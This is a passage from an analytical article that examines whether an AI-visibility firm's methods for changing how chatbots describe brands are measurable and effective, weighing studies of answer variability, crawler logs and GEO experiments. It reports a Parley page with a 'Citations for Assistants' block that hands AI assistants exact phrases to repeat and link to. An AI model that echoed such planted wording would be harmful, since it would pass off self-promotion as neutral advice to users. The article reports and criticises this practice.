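Both findings can be true because the list of brands can vary by chance from answer to answer while each brand's underlying rate of appearing stays the same. Suppose a market has ten brands, and each has an even chance of appearing in any answer, independently of the others. Two answers match only if they agree on all ten brands, and the chance of that is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or about 1 in 1,000. Yet over a few hundred answers, every brand will appear close to 50 percent of the time.

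The lists vary more in some markets than in others. In SparkToro's *Office Hours* (2026), Fishkin explains that greater Los Angeles has only eleven Volvo dealerships, nine of which came up, whereas Google's AI named more than 200 different science fiction novels. He also describes agencies whose clients panic over a screenshot of an answer that leaves them out, and he advises asking the AI again.

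Gumshoe had an obvious interest in finding that tracking works. Fishkin expected to find it pointless, and he still thinks that "any tool that gives a 'ranking position in AI' is full of baloney". He is right about a single answer, but he may be too harsh on tools that average over enough answers. Malthouse and colleagues gave a brand 1 point for first place in a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if it was absent, then averaged the points over all the repeats. Five drill brands, including DeWalt and Ryobi, appeared in every list, so their mention rates were all 100 percent, but their average scores still differed, with DeWalt consistently on top.

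SparkToro's volunteers used their own accounts and settings, so personalisation might explain some of the variation, but it can't explain all of it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh, logged-out session for every ChatGPT and Gemini question, always from the Netherlands, and the recommendations still changed. Of all the products in a pair of ChatGPT answers to the same question, only 18 percent were in both. For two lists of five products, that means one or two in common. The figure was 29 percent for Gemini and 42 percent for AI Overviews. These numbers are somewhat too low, because the method counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

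Mike Sonders, whose company Contender sells an AI search tool, asked the free version of ChatGPT 12 questions about business software, 100 times each. Most of Unusual's customers compete in this kind of market. He reports in Search Engine Land's *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility* that a typical answer named about 10 brands, but the 100 answers together named 44. Only about five of the 44 appeared in at least 80 percent of the answers. For accounting software, these included QuickBooks and Xero.

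Sonders concedes that 100 runs per question is impractical for most companies and suggests that about five are enough to tell whether a brand appears usually, sometimes or never. That is a bit optimistic. Five runs can distinguish QuickBooks from an unknown company, but the client probably already knows that difference. A brand with a true mention rate of 70 percent has a 53 percent chance of appearing in at least four of five answers, which would make it look like one of the dominant brands.

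All of these studies counted names or products, but Unusual sells changes in how AI models describe a brand. There is little evidence on whether those descriptions are stable. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of company reputations by Żatuchin's own research group. In one study of 24 companies, repeated answers had an average similarity of 0.54, where 1 would mean the same content. In the other, which covered 20 brands in six languages, the average stability score was 0.90. These results are too far apart to show whether an AI model that calls a company "niche" today will do so tomorrow.

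### From one month to the next

A client that pays for a three-month project also needs to know whether the score would have changed without the project. Most of the evidence on this comes from Żatuchin, who is affiliated with Rankfor.AI. The company has built his method for repeated questioning into a commercial product, so he has a stake in showing that such measurements work. His papers also share data, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

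In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity 250 questions about five industries in February 2026 and again in September. He asked each question five times per model and counted how often the answers named each of 50 brands. The order of the brands hardly changed between the two dates (the correlation was 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match). But he requested the same model versions both times. OpenAI and Google had released newer ones by September, and shoppers using those may have seen a bigger change.

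A second paper, *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (Żatuchin, 2026), used past answers to predict later ones. Żatuchin asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about three kinds of business software, in three languages, and recorded whether each answer named particular brands. He used these records to calculate the probability that a brand would appear in the next answer to the same question, and fixed his forecasts before collecting more answers. He scored them by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If the forecast is 90 percent and the brand appears, the error is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Always forecasting 50 percent gives an error of 0.25.

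After 52 days, forecasts based on a brand's record for the specific question had an average error of about 0.03, compared with 0.10 for forecasts based on the brand's overall rate. Much of this accuracy came from easy cases. In 183 of 216 combinations of brand and question, the brand had appeared in either all or none of twelve earlier answers. On November 13, 178 of those were unchanged, and none had switched from always to never or the reverse. Rates changed more for brands that had appeared in only some answers. ClickUp, a project management tool, fell from 69 percent of the relevant answers in October to 59 percent three weeks later without a campaign against it.

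This lends some support to Unusual's claim that models hold stable beliefs, at least when it comes to which brands they name. However, the stability is mostly in answers drawn from the model's memory, because Gemini almost never searched the web in these tests unless told to. When he told it to search, the answers that used search were much harder to predict than those that didn't, with an error of 0.078 against 0.021. Buyers usually get answers with web search, which is also the fastest way for a company's new pages to have an effect. Unusual would therefore find the most stable answers the hardest to change.

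The forecasts also transferred poorly to a smaller Gemini model, where their error was three times what it was for Gemini Pro on the same morning. In the study of 50 brands, the three AI systems had the same most frequently named brand for only about 60 percent of the questions. "What AI thinks of you" is an average across systems that often give different answers, and the result depends on how Unusual weights them.

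### How many answers make a score?

Suppose a survey collects 100 answers about Tandry, an invented maker of payroll software, and 20 of them describe it as enterprise-ready, giving it a score of 20. If the answers are independent, the usual formula for the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of answers that describe Tandry that way and n is the total number of answers. Here that gives 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 8 points, so Tandry's true score is probably between 12 and 28.

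Now suppose the 100 answers came from 10 questions asked 10 times each. Answers to the same question tend to agree. A question about security might nearly always produce "enterprise-ready" and a question about price almost never, so asking the security question a tenth time adds little information. The within-question correlation measures this agreement. It is 0 if answers to the same question are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are always identical. At a correlation of 0.5, the 100 answers give only as much information as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent ones. The margin grows to about 18 points, and Tandry's score could be anything from 2 to 38.

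| Survey of Tandry | Total answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, once each | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 10 questions, 10 times each | 100 | 18.4 points |
| 10 questions, 100 times each | 1,000 | 17.6 points |

As the last row shows, a survey can collect ten times as many answers and yield almost no more information, because it has too few different questions. "Thousands of probing questions" is therefore an impressive figure if the questions are all different, but much less so if it counts a few dozen asked repeatedly.

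Tandry can detect smaller changes by asking the same 10 questions before and after a campaign. The 18-point margin allows for those questions being only a sample of what buyers might ask. When the questions stay the same, the differences between them largely cancel out, and a change of about 8 points would be enough to stand out from the noise. But this only shows a change on those 10 questions, and a higher score would be unsurprising if the campaign's web pages were written to answer them. Tandry should therefore withhold some questions from whoever writes the pages and score the campaign on those.

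The number of repeats needed depends on how much the questions differ. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin counted the brands named in each answer and calculated the reliability of the average counts, meaning the share of their variation that comes from real differences between questions and models rather than chance. For 250 varied questions, five runs of each gave a reliability of 0.96. For five versions of one question about Valentine's gifts, five runs gave 0.27, and the true figure could have been anywhere from 0 to 0.52. Five runs are therefore enough to show that questions about consulting and payment services get different answers, but far too few to show that a small change of wording matters.

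Żatuchin therefore recommends a pilot survey to estimate how many times to run each question. For a reliability of 0.8, the number of runs needed is four times the chance variation between repeats divided by the real variation between questions. To compare two versions of a single question on a single model, his simulations suggest 15 to 25 runs of each version. With five runs, the survey would detect even a large difference less than a fifth of the time.

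An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs for everyone. Żatuchin withdrew those recommendations after finding that they were based on artificial data, which his analysis program had generated in place of the real answers. Another test had counted the word "Research" instead of brands. He disclosed all this in detail, and the mistakes were found because the data and code were available to check. If a private scoring system such as Unusual's had a similar mistake, its clients would have no way of finding it.

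### Whose ChatGPT?

A model can give quite different results through a developer interface, which lets a program question it directly, than through the website or app that customers use. This matters because anyone with thousands of questions to ask will be tempted to use the developer interface. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same questions to both within a fraction of a second. On average, only 12 percent of the websites that ChatGPT displayed appeared in both versions, and 61 percent of the pairs had none in common. The researchers tried to use the same model for both, but OpenAI doesn't disclose which one its website gives to users who aren't logged in, so different models may account for part of the gap.

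The developer version of ChatGPT also displayed manufacturers' websites more often than the public version, which relied more on technology publications such as TechRadar. The researchers consider their sorting of websites exploratory. If it holds up, a survey through the developer interface would exaggerate how much the public version relies on a company's own pages. That error would benefit a firm that writes and hosts such pages.

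Most of the evidence that answers are stable comes from developer interfaces with little or no web search, while the evidence that they change comes mainly from the products people use. Unusual has not disclosed which kind of access it relies on. AI companies can also alter a model's behaviour without changing its name or version number, so a client's score may rise in a month when nobody did any work for the client. The simplest safeguard is to ask the model the same questions about a few competitors on the same days. If their scores rise just as much, a change to the model probably caused the increase.

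## How does a company try to change what AI says about it?

A company can't edit ChatGPT, so it has to change the sources ChatGPT uses. Unusual said in its September 2025 launch announcement on Y Combinator's site that it publishes pages about its clients for AI models to find, identifies the outside media that models use as sources in each client's industry, and reports on why the models recommend what they do.

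Unusual compares the pages to "a reference manual for your company". They are supposed to contain details that models look for and can't find, such as which security audits a product has passed. Jack told SiliconANGLE that a model should be equipped to represent a client however detailed the customer's question is, and few home pages are that detailed. Unusual keeps a manual about itself on a subdomain, a separate part of its website with its own address.

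A company has much less control over outside media. Suppose AI models keep citing one trade magazine's annual comparison of payroll software. Unusual can point this out to Tandry, an invented payroll company, and Tandry can send the magazine its data or offer a free trial, but the editor decides what to print.

The reports determine what the pages need to cover and which outside media matter. According to its current profile, Unusual now starts by diagnosing the cause of a misperception, then agrees on "marketing, sales, and product strategies" with the client, and only then builds content. The addition of "product" means that Unusual may now advise clients to change what they sell as well as what they publish.

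### How a new page reaches an answer

Suppose Tandry publishes a page saying that it runs payroll in 30 countries. ChatGPT can't use the page until one of OpenAI's crawlers has found it. Crawlers are programs that visit websites and copy their pages, and OpenAI describes several in its documentation. OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search feature, and GPTBot collects pages that may be used to train future models. ChatGPT-User opens a page when a user's question requires it.

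Even when the page is available to search, ChatGPT has to write a query that matches it, pick it out of the results and use it in the answer. A buyer who asks for "good payroll software" may never trigger a search about countries. A later model could also learn the fact from pages GPTBot collects for training, but this takes longer, and OpenAI doesn't promise to train on any particular page.

Google's AI answers draw on its ordinary search index. Google's May 2026 guide for website owners says a page can appear in an AI answer only if it is also eligible to appear in normal search results with a short extract. Google's model runs several related searches for one question. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, it might look up herbicides, chemical-free weed removal, and weed prevention. This gives a page on a narrow topic more chances to come up.

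Some companies have published versions of their websites just for machines. In its guide, Google calls this unnecessary and advises against rewriting text specially for AI. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reports that Google updated the guide in June to clarify that its search ignores llms.txt files, which list a site's most important pages for AI models.

Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, an AI search analytics company, checked whether content made for AI systems gets cited on five websites that had it. Search Engine Land's *Why LLM-only pages aren’t the answer to AI search* reports that only six of nearly 18,000 citations went to llms.txt files. Plain-text copies of ordinary pages got none, except on GitHub, where the plain-text files are the ordinary pages. Separate AI sections received 0.5 percent of the citations on one site and 16 percent on another, where the section had a lot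 of information that appeared nowhere else on the site. Landwehr wrote his prompts to bring up this material, so the shares in normal use are probably lower.

Unusual's manuals are ordinary public web pages, so the poor results for special file formats don't apply to them. But Landwehr's results suggest that a manual is worth having only if it contains facts that the client's main website lacks.

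### What a crawler's visit shows

Unusual also tracks AI crawlers' visits to a client's content, and tells clients that this helps them measure their return on investment. A web server can record such visits by logging the time of each request, the page requested and the label the visitor gives itself, such as "GPTBot". Anyone can fake the label, but OpenAI publishes the internet addresses its bots use, so a tracker can check the visitor's address as well.

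The visits are much harder to interpret. A page that GPTBot visits can't affect a model's memory until OpenAI trains a new model on it. ChatGPT's search may be able to find a page after OAI-SearchBot visits, but nobody may ever ask a question that leads to it. The bot's name doesn't always show which purpose a visit served, because OpenAI may use a single crawl for both training and search if a website allows both bots.

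A client who sees a thousand AI visits in a month may be seeing mostly crawlers that collect training data. *terms.txt* (2026) gives figures from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects many websites. In June 2026, training made up 52 percent of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classified by purpose, and crawlers with mixed purposes made up more than 36 percent, which leaves less than 12 percent for everything else.

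A visit from ChatGPT-User is better evidence, because it usually means someone's question led ChatGPT to open the page. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* lists equivalent bots for Anthropic and Perplexity. But the chatbot may still leave the page out of its answer. Unusual may also have asked the question itself, since a firm that asks chatbots hundreds of questions about a client will cause some of these visits if web search is on. Unusual would have to subtract those visits before counting the rest as buyer interest.

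Visit counts can also understate how much a page matters. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of website server logs, reports that AI search agents reuse a fetched page across different users' accounts, so one visit may serve several answers. A count of crawler visits shows that crawlers can reach the page, but the client would have to look for a return on investment in its sales.

### The Parley pages

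Unusual's launch announcement gave one example of results, involving Parley, whose AI software helps immigration lawyers draft visa applications. Unusual found a gap in Perplexity's information about law-firm AI tools that comply with SOC 2, a standard for independent audits of how companies protect data. It automatically published two pages to fill it. Within a month, according to Unusual, both were among the top three "most important citations" for the topic.

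Pages with the same two titles appear on a Parley subdomain. Parley's *Model Use, Data Flows, and Isolation by Firm* opens with a notice that the page is "optimized for AI assistants and search engines" and directs people to the main site. It then explains how Parley keeps each law firm's files separate and answers questions such as whether Parley trains public AI models on client data (it says no). Parley's *Encryption, Access Controls, and Audit Logging* matches Parley's security features to the requirements of SOC 2 and European data protection law. A lawyer who asked Perplexity whether Parley mixes different firms' files could get a direct answer from these pages, which helps both the lawyer and Parley.

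It is hard to tell how successful this was because Unusual doesn't explain how it ranked citations by importance, how many questions it asked, or how many other pages covered the subject. SOC 2 compliance in AI for law firms is a narrow topic. If only a handful of pages discuss it, a place in the top three isn't much of an achievement.

The result may also depend on how Unusual collected the answers. In the home internet data that Chen and Koudas analysed, 96 percent of Perplexity's answers contained no citations, although other researchers have found that Perplexity searches the web every time. The most likely explanation is that the collection method lost the links. Anyone who ranks Perplexity's citations should explain how they collected them.

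Even a high place among the citations wouldn't show how much Parley's pages contributed to an answer. They might have supplied most of it or only been linked at the end of a sentence. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) treats contributing to an answer as a separate stage from being chosen as a source. The list of citations can also be incomplete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited many more relevant websites than they cited.

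Most importantly, Unusual doesn't report whether Perplexity began to mention or recommend Parley more often, or whether Parley gained any customers. In its announcement, Unusual promises to improve how AI talks about a brand and to bring the brand more leads, but the Parley example doesn't show either result.

An outsider would also struggle to check the main fact on the pages. Parley's *SOC 2 Type II* says the audit covered January to June 2025, but Parley gives the auditor's name only to customers and prospects who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Companies often keep such reports confidential, and nothing suggests that the claim is false. But if a lawyer reads in a Perplexity answer that Parley has passed the audit, the answer is probably just a repetition of what Parley says about itself.

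### Jack's advice on writing for models

Jack told AdExchanger that AI models prefer informational language, "almost like a scientific research paper". He often advises clients to "give some kudos to their competitors", so that their own strengths stand out by comparison. He also recommends articles about the specific uses a brand wants to advertise. Tandry might write about paying seasonal workers in three countries and admit that a rival is cheaper for a business with five employees.

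Jack would let people read the pages he writes for AI. He rejects cloaking, which means showing a search engine one page and human visitors another. He also wants the client's ordinary pages to rank above them in search, since the AI pages would bore a human reader. The AI pages therefore have to rank high enough for a model to find them, but below the ordinary pages. This is probably possible if they answer narrow questions that the ordinary pages don't cover.

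For outside media, he recommends earning mentions on the platforms that influence models most. He advises against praising one's own company on Reddit, and says of Unusual, "We're not really candidates for dishonesty".

Other pages on Parley's AI subdomain don't follow this advice. Parley's *Security and Compliance Overview* compares the product with unnamed "Generic Legal AI Tools" on ten features and favors Parley on all of them. Parley's *Press Features and Industry Recognition* describes the company as a "widely recognized leader" and includes a block headed "Citations for Assistants", which lists four exact phrases for AI assistants to use and link to Parley's website. Neither page names Unusual, so someone else may have written them. The press page's information is dated June 2025, about half a year before Jack's interview, and his views may have changed in between.

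Google's guide contradicts Jack on one point by telling website owners they don't need to write in a special way for AI. It also warns against making a separate page for every variation of a search. Doing so breaks Google's spam policy if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Two pages about Parley's security don't come close to breaking that policy, but a service that publishes pages automatically could soon break it.

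### Ordinary GEO and "What Gets Cited"

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from a 2023 paper by Pranjal Aggarwal and co-authors. They tested whether rewriting a web page made an AI answer reflect it more, while keeping the set of pages available to the engine the same. According to *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), their rewrites included more authoritative phrasing, added citations and more fluent prose.

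GEO in this original sense starts with a page that the engine has already found. In its launch announcement, Unusual describes its work as "a lot more than GEO/AEO", which is true compared with what the 2023 paper describes, but less true compared with what its rivals do now.

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) report the most detailed test of which page features matter. All three work at Sprinklr, a software company that has tried out a GEO checklist based on the results. They took 100 product reviews in 50 categories and replaced the real brand names with invented ones, so that fame couldn't affect the outcome. They then used GPT-4o to produce pairs of reviews that differed in only one of 18 features. In one pair, a robot vacuum either "delivers" strong suction or "might possibly deliver" it.

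The researchers gave a model a shopping question and one such pair of reviews, presented as the only results of a web search, and recorded which review it cited first. They tested each feature with 80 pairs, three wordings of the question for each pair, and both orders of the reviews, and ran everything five times. That makes 80 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 2,400 trials per feature for each model, except for the test of list order, which needed half as many. Across six models, they ran 252,000 trials.

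The table gives the results as odds. Odds of 1 mean that the feature made no difference, and odds of 3 mean that the expected winner would win three times for every loss if neither review had the advantage of being listed first. Because the models differed a lot, the table shows the lowest and highest figure for each feature.

| Expected winner | Lowest odds in any model | Highest odds in any model |
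|---|---|---|
| Listed first, not second | 1,795 | over 10,000 |
| About the right product | 221 | over 10,000 |
| Dated 2026, not 2019 | 14.4 | over 10,000 |
| Gives technical specifications | 8.6 | over 10,000 |
| Gives the price | 6.3 | over 10,000 |
| Uses the words in the question | 6.0 | 40 |
| Confident, not hedged | 2.7 | 754 |
| Gives evidence for its claims | 2.1 | over 10,000 |
| Compares the product with others | 1.6 | 7.5 |
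| Neutral, not promotional | 1.3 | 362 |
| Clear sections, not dense paragraphs | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The very high figures mean only that one review won nearly every time, and the researchers caution against reading them as exact. The researchers list topic, list position, price and date as "gatekeepers" with odds above 100 in all six models, but their figures support this only for topic and list position.

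Position in the list had such a large effect that a modest improvement in the text would probably not make up for a lower position. A company can't edit its position directly. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore recommend first checking whether an engine cites the brand's pages at all and, if it doesn't, working on search ranking before changing the text.

Jack's advice holds up in part. Comparisons with other products helped in at least four of the six models, although the study didn't test praise for competitors. Neutral language did little, with odds of 1.3 to 2.1 in five models. The 362 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a calculation the researchers flagged as unreliable. Specifications and evidence, which good scientific papers also contain, made a bigger difference. But scientists also hedge a lot, and a client who copied that habit would probably do worse, because hedging hurt in the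 study.

A missing price is likely to matter to Unusual's customers, because software companies often ask large buyers to contact them for a quote. Vishwakarma and colleagues mark "Contact us for pricing details" as a fault in their sample page. Tandry could publish a starting price and still negotiate.

The experiment was much simpler than a real search, in which ChatGPT consults about 26 pages instead of two and recognises many of the brands on them. Some of the models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026. The biggest limitation for Unusual's purposes is that the study measured which pages the models cited, not how they described the brands. A model could cite Tandry's page first and still call Tandry a niche product for startups.

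### Facts, wording and reputation

All this advice mixes three kinds of change that need different evidence. A company can add facts missing from the web, reword facts already there, or change its product or its reputation with outsiders.

If Tandry runs payroll in 30 countries and no web page mentions it, a new page gives AI models information they couldn't have gotten elsewhere. Unusual's idea of knowledge gaps fits this case best. The Sprinklr experiment's results for prices and specifications are encouraging for this kind of page, as are Landwehr's results for AI pages with unique information.

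If Tandry's website already lists the countries, Tandry can move the list to the top of the page, or replace "global teams" with "multinational employers". Models may then pick up the fact more often, though the page gives them no new information about the company. Rewording can easily add a new claim, however. Wen and colleagues point out that making a sentence more confident changes only its wording, unless it also makes a stronger factual claim. For example, "Tandry runs payroll in 30 countries" is a stronger claim than "Tandry can arrange payroll in up to 30 countries through partners", and it may be false.

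But suppose reviewers call Tandry unsuitable for large employers because it can't handle union pay scales. Tandry then has to build the feature, win some large customers and persuade reviewers to look again. That could take a year, and its engineers and sales staff would do most of the work. Unusual can help by showing which weakness AI models mention most and which reviewers they cite.

Real projects combine these changes. Parley's new pages cite its existing privacy policy for the SOC 2 certification, so they partly repackaged a public fact, though some of the detail about separating law firms' files may have been new. A client that wants to know which changes raise its score should make them at different times. If Tandry publishes a manual, rewrites its home page and wins over a leading reviewer in the same month, it won't know from a higher score which of the three to pay for again.

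## Do these methods work?

Unusual's main evidence that its method works is a three-month project with Reducto, the document-reading company that AI models had described as niche software for startups. In the funding announcement carried by MarTech Series, Unusual said that Reducto's score for "enterprise readiness" rose from 18 to 54 out of 100 during the project. A customer story, *Reducto boosts AI perception and enterprise visibility with Unusual*, reports the same threefold increase and says that Reducto's share of citations for relevant prompts rose elevenfold.

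The elevenfold rise is hard to interpret without a starting point. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so Reducto must have started with at most about 9 percent of the citations. It could have gone from 5 percent to 55, or from 0.2 percent to 2.2. Unusual also publishes new pages for its clients, and the "relevant prompts" may be the ones those pages answer. If so, a big multiple is easy to get, because Reducto had hardly any relevant pages to be cited at the start.

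The score's 36-point rise is too large to be sampling error in a survey of any reasonable size. AI models probably answered Unusual's questions differently by the end, but that doesn't show that Unusual caused the change.

### What else could have raised Reducto's score

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and Google released Gemini 3, during the project, which probably ran from the autumn of 2025 to the end of the year. Unusual updates its tools when new models appear, so its first and last surveys about Reducto may well have used different models.

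In Unusual's own study of where brands drop out of AI recommendations, Jack and colleagues put the same 50 buying questions to several models. GPT-5.4 named an average of 10.6 brands per answer, and its successor GPT-5.5 named 16.4. A company that counted its mentions before and after that update could have seen a rise without doing anything. Some updates change the number of brands much less. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 named an average of 12.4, and Opus 4.7 named 13.0.

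Changing the search tool can have a similar effect. Jack and colleagues also replaced the AI companies' own web search with two outside search services. Of the specialist firms that appeared at all, 60 percent appeared only with the outside services. A small company's visibility could therefore change a lot if OpenAI altered how ChatGPT searches, even if the model and the web stayed the same.

Reducto was also growing fast. First Round Review's *Reducto's Path to Product-Market Fit*, published earlier in 2025 by one of Reducto's investors, reports that within a year the company had raised a $24.5 million Series A and won a Fortune 10 customer. In October, Andreessen Horowitz's *Investing in Reducto* announced the venture firm's own investment. Such announcements usually bring news coverage, and an AI model that searches the web can find both. A model that read about a large new funding round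 might reasonably conclude that Reducto was ready for bigger customers.

The timing also offers some support for Unusual. An investor's magazine had mentioned Reducto's Fortune 10 customer before the project, yet Reducto scored only 18. One mention was evidently not enough to make models call the product enterprise-ready, which fits Unusual's view that such facts have to be easy to find.

How wrong the models were is also debatable. SiliconANGLE reported that they classified Reducto as "growth-stage", which is a fair description of a company between its first large funding rounds. Reducto also still wants startups as customers. In September, Reducto (2026) published a page on its AI subdomain for founders of "AI-native startups", promising to serve teams "from seed to scale". A model that recommends Reducto to a startup based on this page is using it correctly.

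The choice of questions may explain part of the rise as well. For *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) first asked OpenAI and Anthropic models 50 buying questions 30 times each. They then took about 20 questions and asked each in several different wordings, 20 times per wording. The results are easiest to picture with answers that recommend five brands each:

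- Two answers to an identical question had three or four brands in common.
- When only the wording changed, for example from "best CRM" to "top CRM" (software for keeping track of customers), they had about two in common.
- When the new wording also narrowed the question, for example to startups with fewer than 50 people, they had about one.

Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference.

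The paper goes too far in concluding that nobody can attribute week-to-week changes on a fixed set of questions to either the model or the content, because wording that stays the same can't cause a change. The problem with a fixed set is that a gain on one wording may not carry over to the wordings buyers use. Jack and colleagues direct this criticism at rival firms that count mentions, but it applies to Reducto's score too. Without seeing the questions, an outsider can't tell how many wordings they covered or whether they were the same at the start and the end.

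Finally, selection can make a method look more effective than it is. A consultant who scores a client on twenty attributes and works on the worst one has probably picked an attribute whose score was low partly by chance. That score would tend to rise in the next survey even if nobody did anything, which is called regression to the mean. In a large survey, this would account for a few points at most. The choice of Reducto as the example matters more, because Unusual said it had dozens of customers in January 2026 and published a before-and-after score for only one. If scores drift up and down for the reasons above, the best result among several dozen clients will look impressive whether or not the method works.

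### The comparison that would settle it

A fair test has to estimate what would have happened to Reducto's score without Unusual. Surveying competitors alongside Reducto would give a first estimate. Suppose three other document-reading companies that did no such work went from an average score of 30 to 50 over the same three months. The estimated effect of the project would then be Reducto's rise minus theirs:

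(54 − 18) − (50 − 30) = 16 points

The other 20 points would probably have come anyway, mostly from changes to the models. (The competitors' scores here are invented, since Unusual has published none.)

This comparison can't rule out Reducto's own growth as the cause, because its funding and big customers didn't help its competitors. Ruling that out requires comparing different questions about Reducto. Suppose Unusual found twenty knowledge gaps, such as missing details about security audits or guaranteed response times. It could pick ten at random, publish pages about those immediately, and wait three months before covering the other ten. A new model or a burst of press coverage would affect both groups of questions about equally. If the answers improved more on the first ten, the pages would almost certainly be the reason.

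The test could underestimate the effect, because a page about security might also improve answers about response times. But it would be easy to run, since Unusual would write the same pages anyway and the client would only have to wait for some of them.

Unusual knows that this kind of evidence is missing. Jack and colleagues give marketing advice for each type of brand in their audit, from comparison pages for category leaders to third-party lists for specialists. But they concede that the advice rests on an interpretation of where brands dropped out, and that testing it would take an experiment that "this paper does not attempt". The experiment would place third-party pages about some little-known brands and compare the change with that for a control group. Unusual has the clients, survey software and publishing system to run a version of it more easily than almost anyone.

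Reducto's co-founder Raunak Chowdhuri said in the announcement that "we now have more control over how LLMs represent us". He is in a good position to know whether the answers about his company improved, but he has no better way than anyone else of knowing why, unless he saw a comparison that Unusual hasn't published.

### The 40 percent rise in AI traffic

Unusual has also advertised that a typical customer gets over 40 percent more traffic from AI models within a month of going live. *Unusual B2B Case Studies & Customer Successes* says that customers' leads from AI grow by an average of 40 percent per month. The first claim is about visits over a single month, while the second is about continuing growth in potential customers. At that rate, a customer's monthly leads from AI would be about 57 times as high after a year.

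Microsoft Clarity's *AI Traffic Converts at 3x the Rate of Other Channels (Study)* examined more than 1,200 publisher and news sites and found that visits from AI products rose 155.6 percent in eight months, or about 12 percent a month. If Unusual's customers would have seen the same growth without it, roughly 12 of the 40 percentage points are not due to Unusual. News sites are a poor match for software companies, though, so the right figure could be higher or lower.

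Averi's *Attribution for AI-Referred Traffic*, a marketing company's blog post, cites a much higher estimate, credited to the research firm Forrester, that AI traffic is growing by more than 40 percent a month. At that rate, Unusual's customers would be doing no better than average. But the same passage reports that AI visits to the 1,000 largest websites grew 357 percent in a year, or about 13.5 percent a month. Both figures could be true only if the largest sites were growing far more slowly than the rest, so the lower rate is the safer baseline.

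The small number of visits from chatbots is another problem. Microsoft Clarity found that AI products still supplied less than 1 percent of visits to the sites it studied. A software company with 10,000 visits a month might get 50 of them from chatbots. A 40 percent increase would be 20 more visits, which a recommendation in one popular newsletter could easily account for.

Unusual could test the claim by letting half of its new customers, chosen at random, start a month later than the rest. The difference in growth between the two groups during that month would be a good estimate of what the service adds. According to a second customer story, AI traffic doubled at a company named Summit. Traffic growing at 12 percent a month doubles in six months without any help, so judging this result also requires knowing how long the doubling took and how much AI traffic to similar sites grew.

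### Rewriting a page, with everything else held still

Unlike Unusual's examples, some tests by independent researchers were controlled, although they measured rankings and citations rather than descriptions. Monaco and colleagues ran the cleanest one. Their survey of Italian shopping questions had shown how much AI models favour famous brands, but not whether the models favoured the brands' names or their products. To find out, the researchers collected five real product pages for each of 24 of the questions. They gave a model all five pages, with web search turned off, and asked it to rank them.

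The researchers changed only one page in each set, chosen because models had tended to place it in the middle. In some versions they replaced the brand and product names with other real names or with invented ones. In others they kept the names and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the text to put the key information first and add headings and lists, to make the prose more fluent, or to make it sound more authoritative. A second model checked that no fact had been added or lost, and the length had to stay within 15 percent of the original. Four models ranked the pages in many different orders, producing 48,000 rankings in total.

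| Change to the page | Places gained, out of five |
|---|---|
| Real brand and product, not invented ones | 0.44 |
| Less popular real brand, not an invented brand | 0.19 |
| Real product name, not an invented one | 0.14 |
| More popular real brand, not a less popular one | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Rewritten text, not the original | 0.02 (could be chance) |

A gain of 0.02 places means the rewritten page moved up one place in about one of every 45 rankings. The experiment was large enough to rule out an average gain of more than 0.05 places, so any effect of rewriting is too small to be worth paying for.

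The brand name mattered about twenty times as much. But the fourth row suggests that fame itself didn't help. With the same text, a very popular brand did no better than a less popular one, though any real brand did better than an invented one. The deciding factor seems to be whether the model recognizes the company at all. That puts a startup that launched after the models were trained at a disadvantage, which it can't fix by changing the style of its website. Monaco and colleagues suggest that such a company may gain more from becoming known on the sites that models learn from and search.

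When the researchers removed all the names, the models could still identify a page's brand 38 percent of the time, so a page with an invented name may have looked suspicious to a model that recognised the real brand. However, the brand effect was no larger on the pages that the models recognised more often.

These results differ from those of the Sprinklr experiment, where confident wording often won, mostly because the two experiments were set up differently. Sprinklr's paired reviews differed in only one feature, so even a slight preference could decide the result. Monaco and colleagues used five pages about different real products, so other differences between the pages could outweigh a slight preference for confident prose. Several of Sprinklr's strongest features, such as prices and specifications, were also facts, which Monaco and colleagues deliberately left unchanged. Clear structure,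 the only feature both teams tested in nearly the same form, had little effect in either study.

### Why the benchmarks disagree

The best-known figure in favour of GEO is much larger. Aggarwal and co-authors reported in 2023 that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40 percent. The most successful methods added statistics, quotations and citations.

Later benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and pages) have been less encouraging. *C-SEO Bench* (2025), by Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, tested rewriting methods on question answering and product recommendation, in three subject areas each. Most methods had little effect, and many lowered the page's ranking. Moving a page higher in the list given to the model worked much better, which agrees with Sprinklr's finding about list position.

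*E-GEO* (2025) is more favourable. It pairs more than 7,000 detailed shopping requests with product listings, and its researchers tested 15 common rewriting tips. They then wrote a program that repeatedly revised the rewriting instructions and kept the versions that raised a listing's rank. The resulting instructions significantly outperformed the common tips and were much the same across product types.

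*SAGEO Arena* (2026) tested existing rewriting methods in a complete search system, where a page had to be found and ranked before a model could read it. Most of these tests skip that step. The methods were largely impractical and often made pages harder to find. Keeping the page's structural information, such as the hidden labels that mark which number is the price for search engines, reduced the damage.

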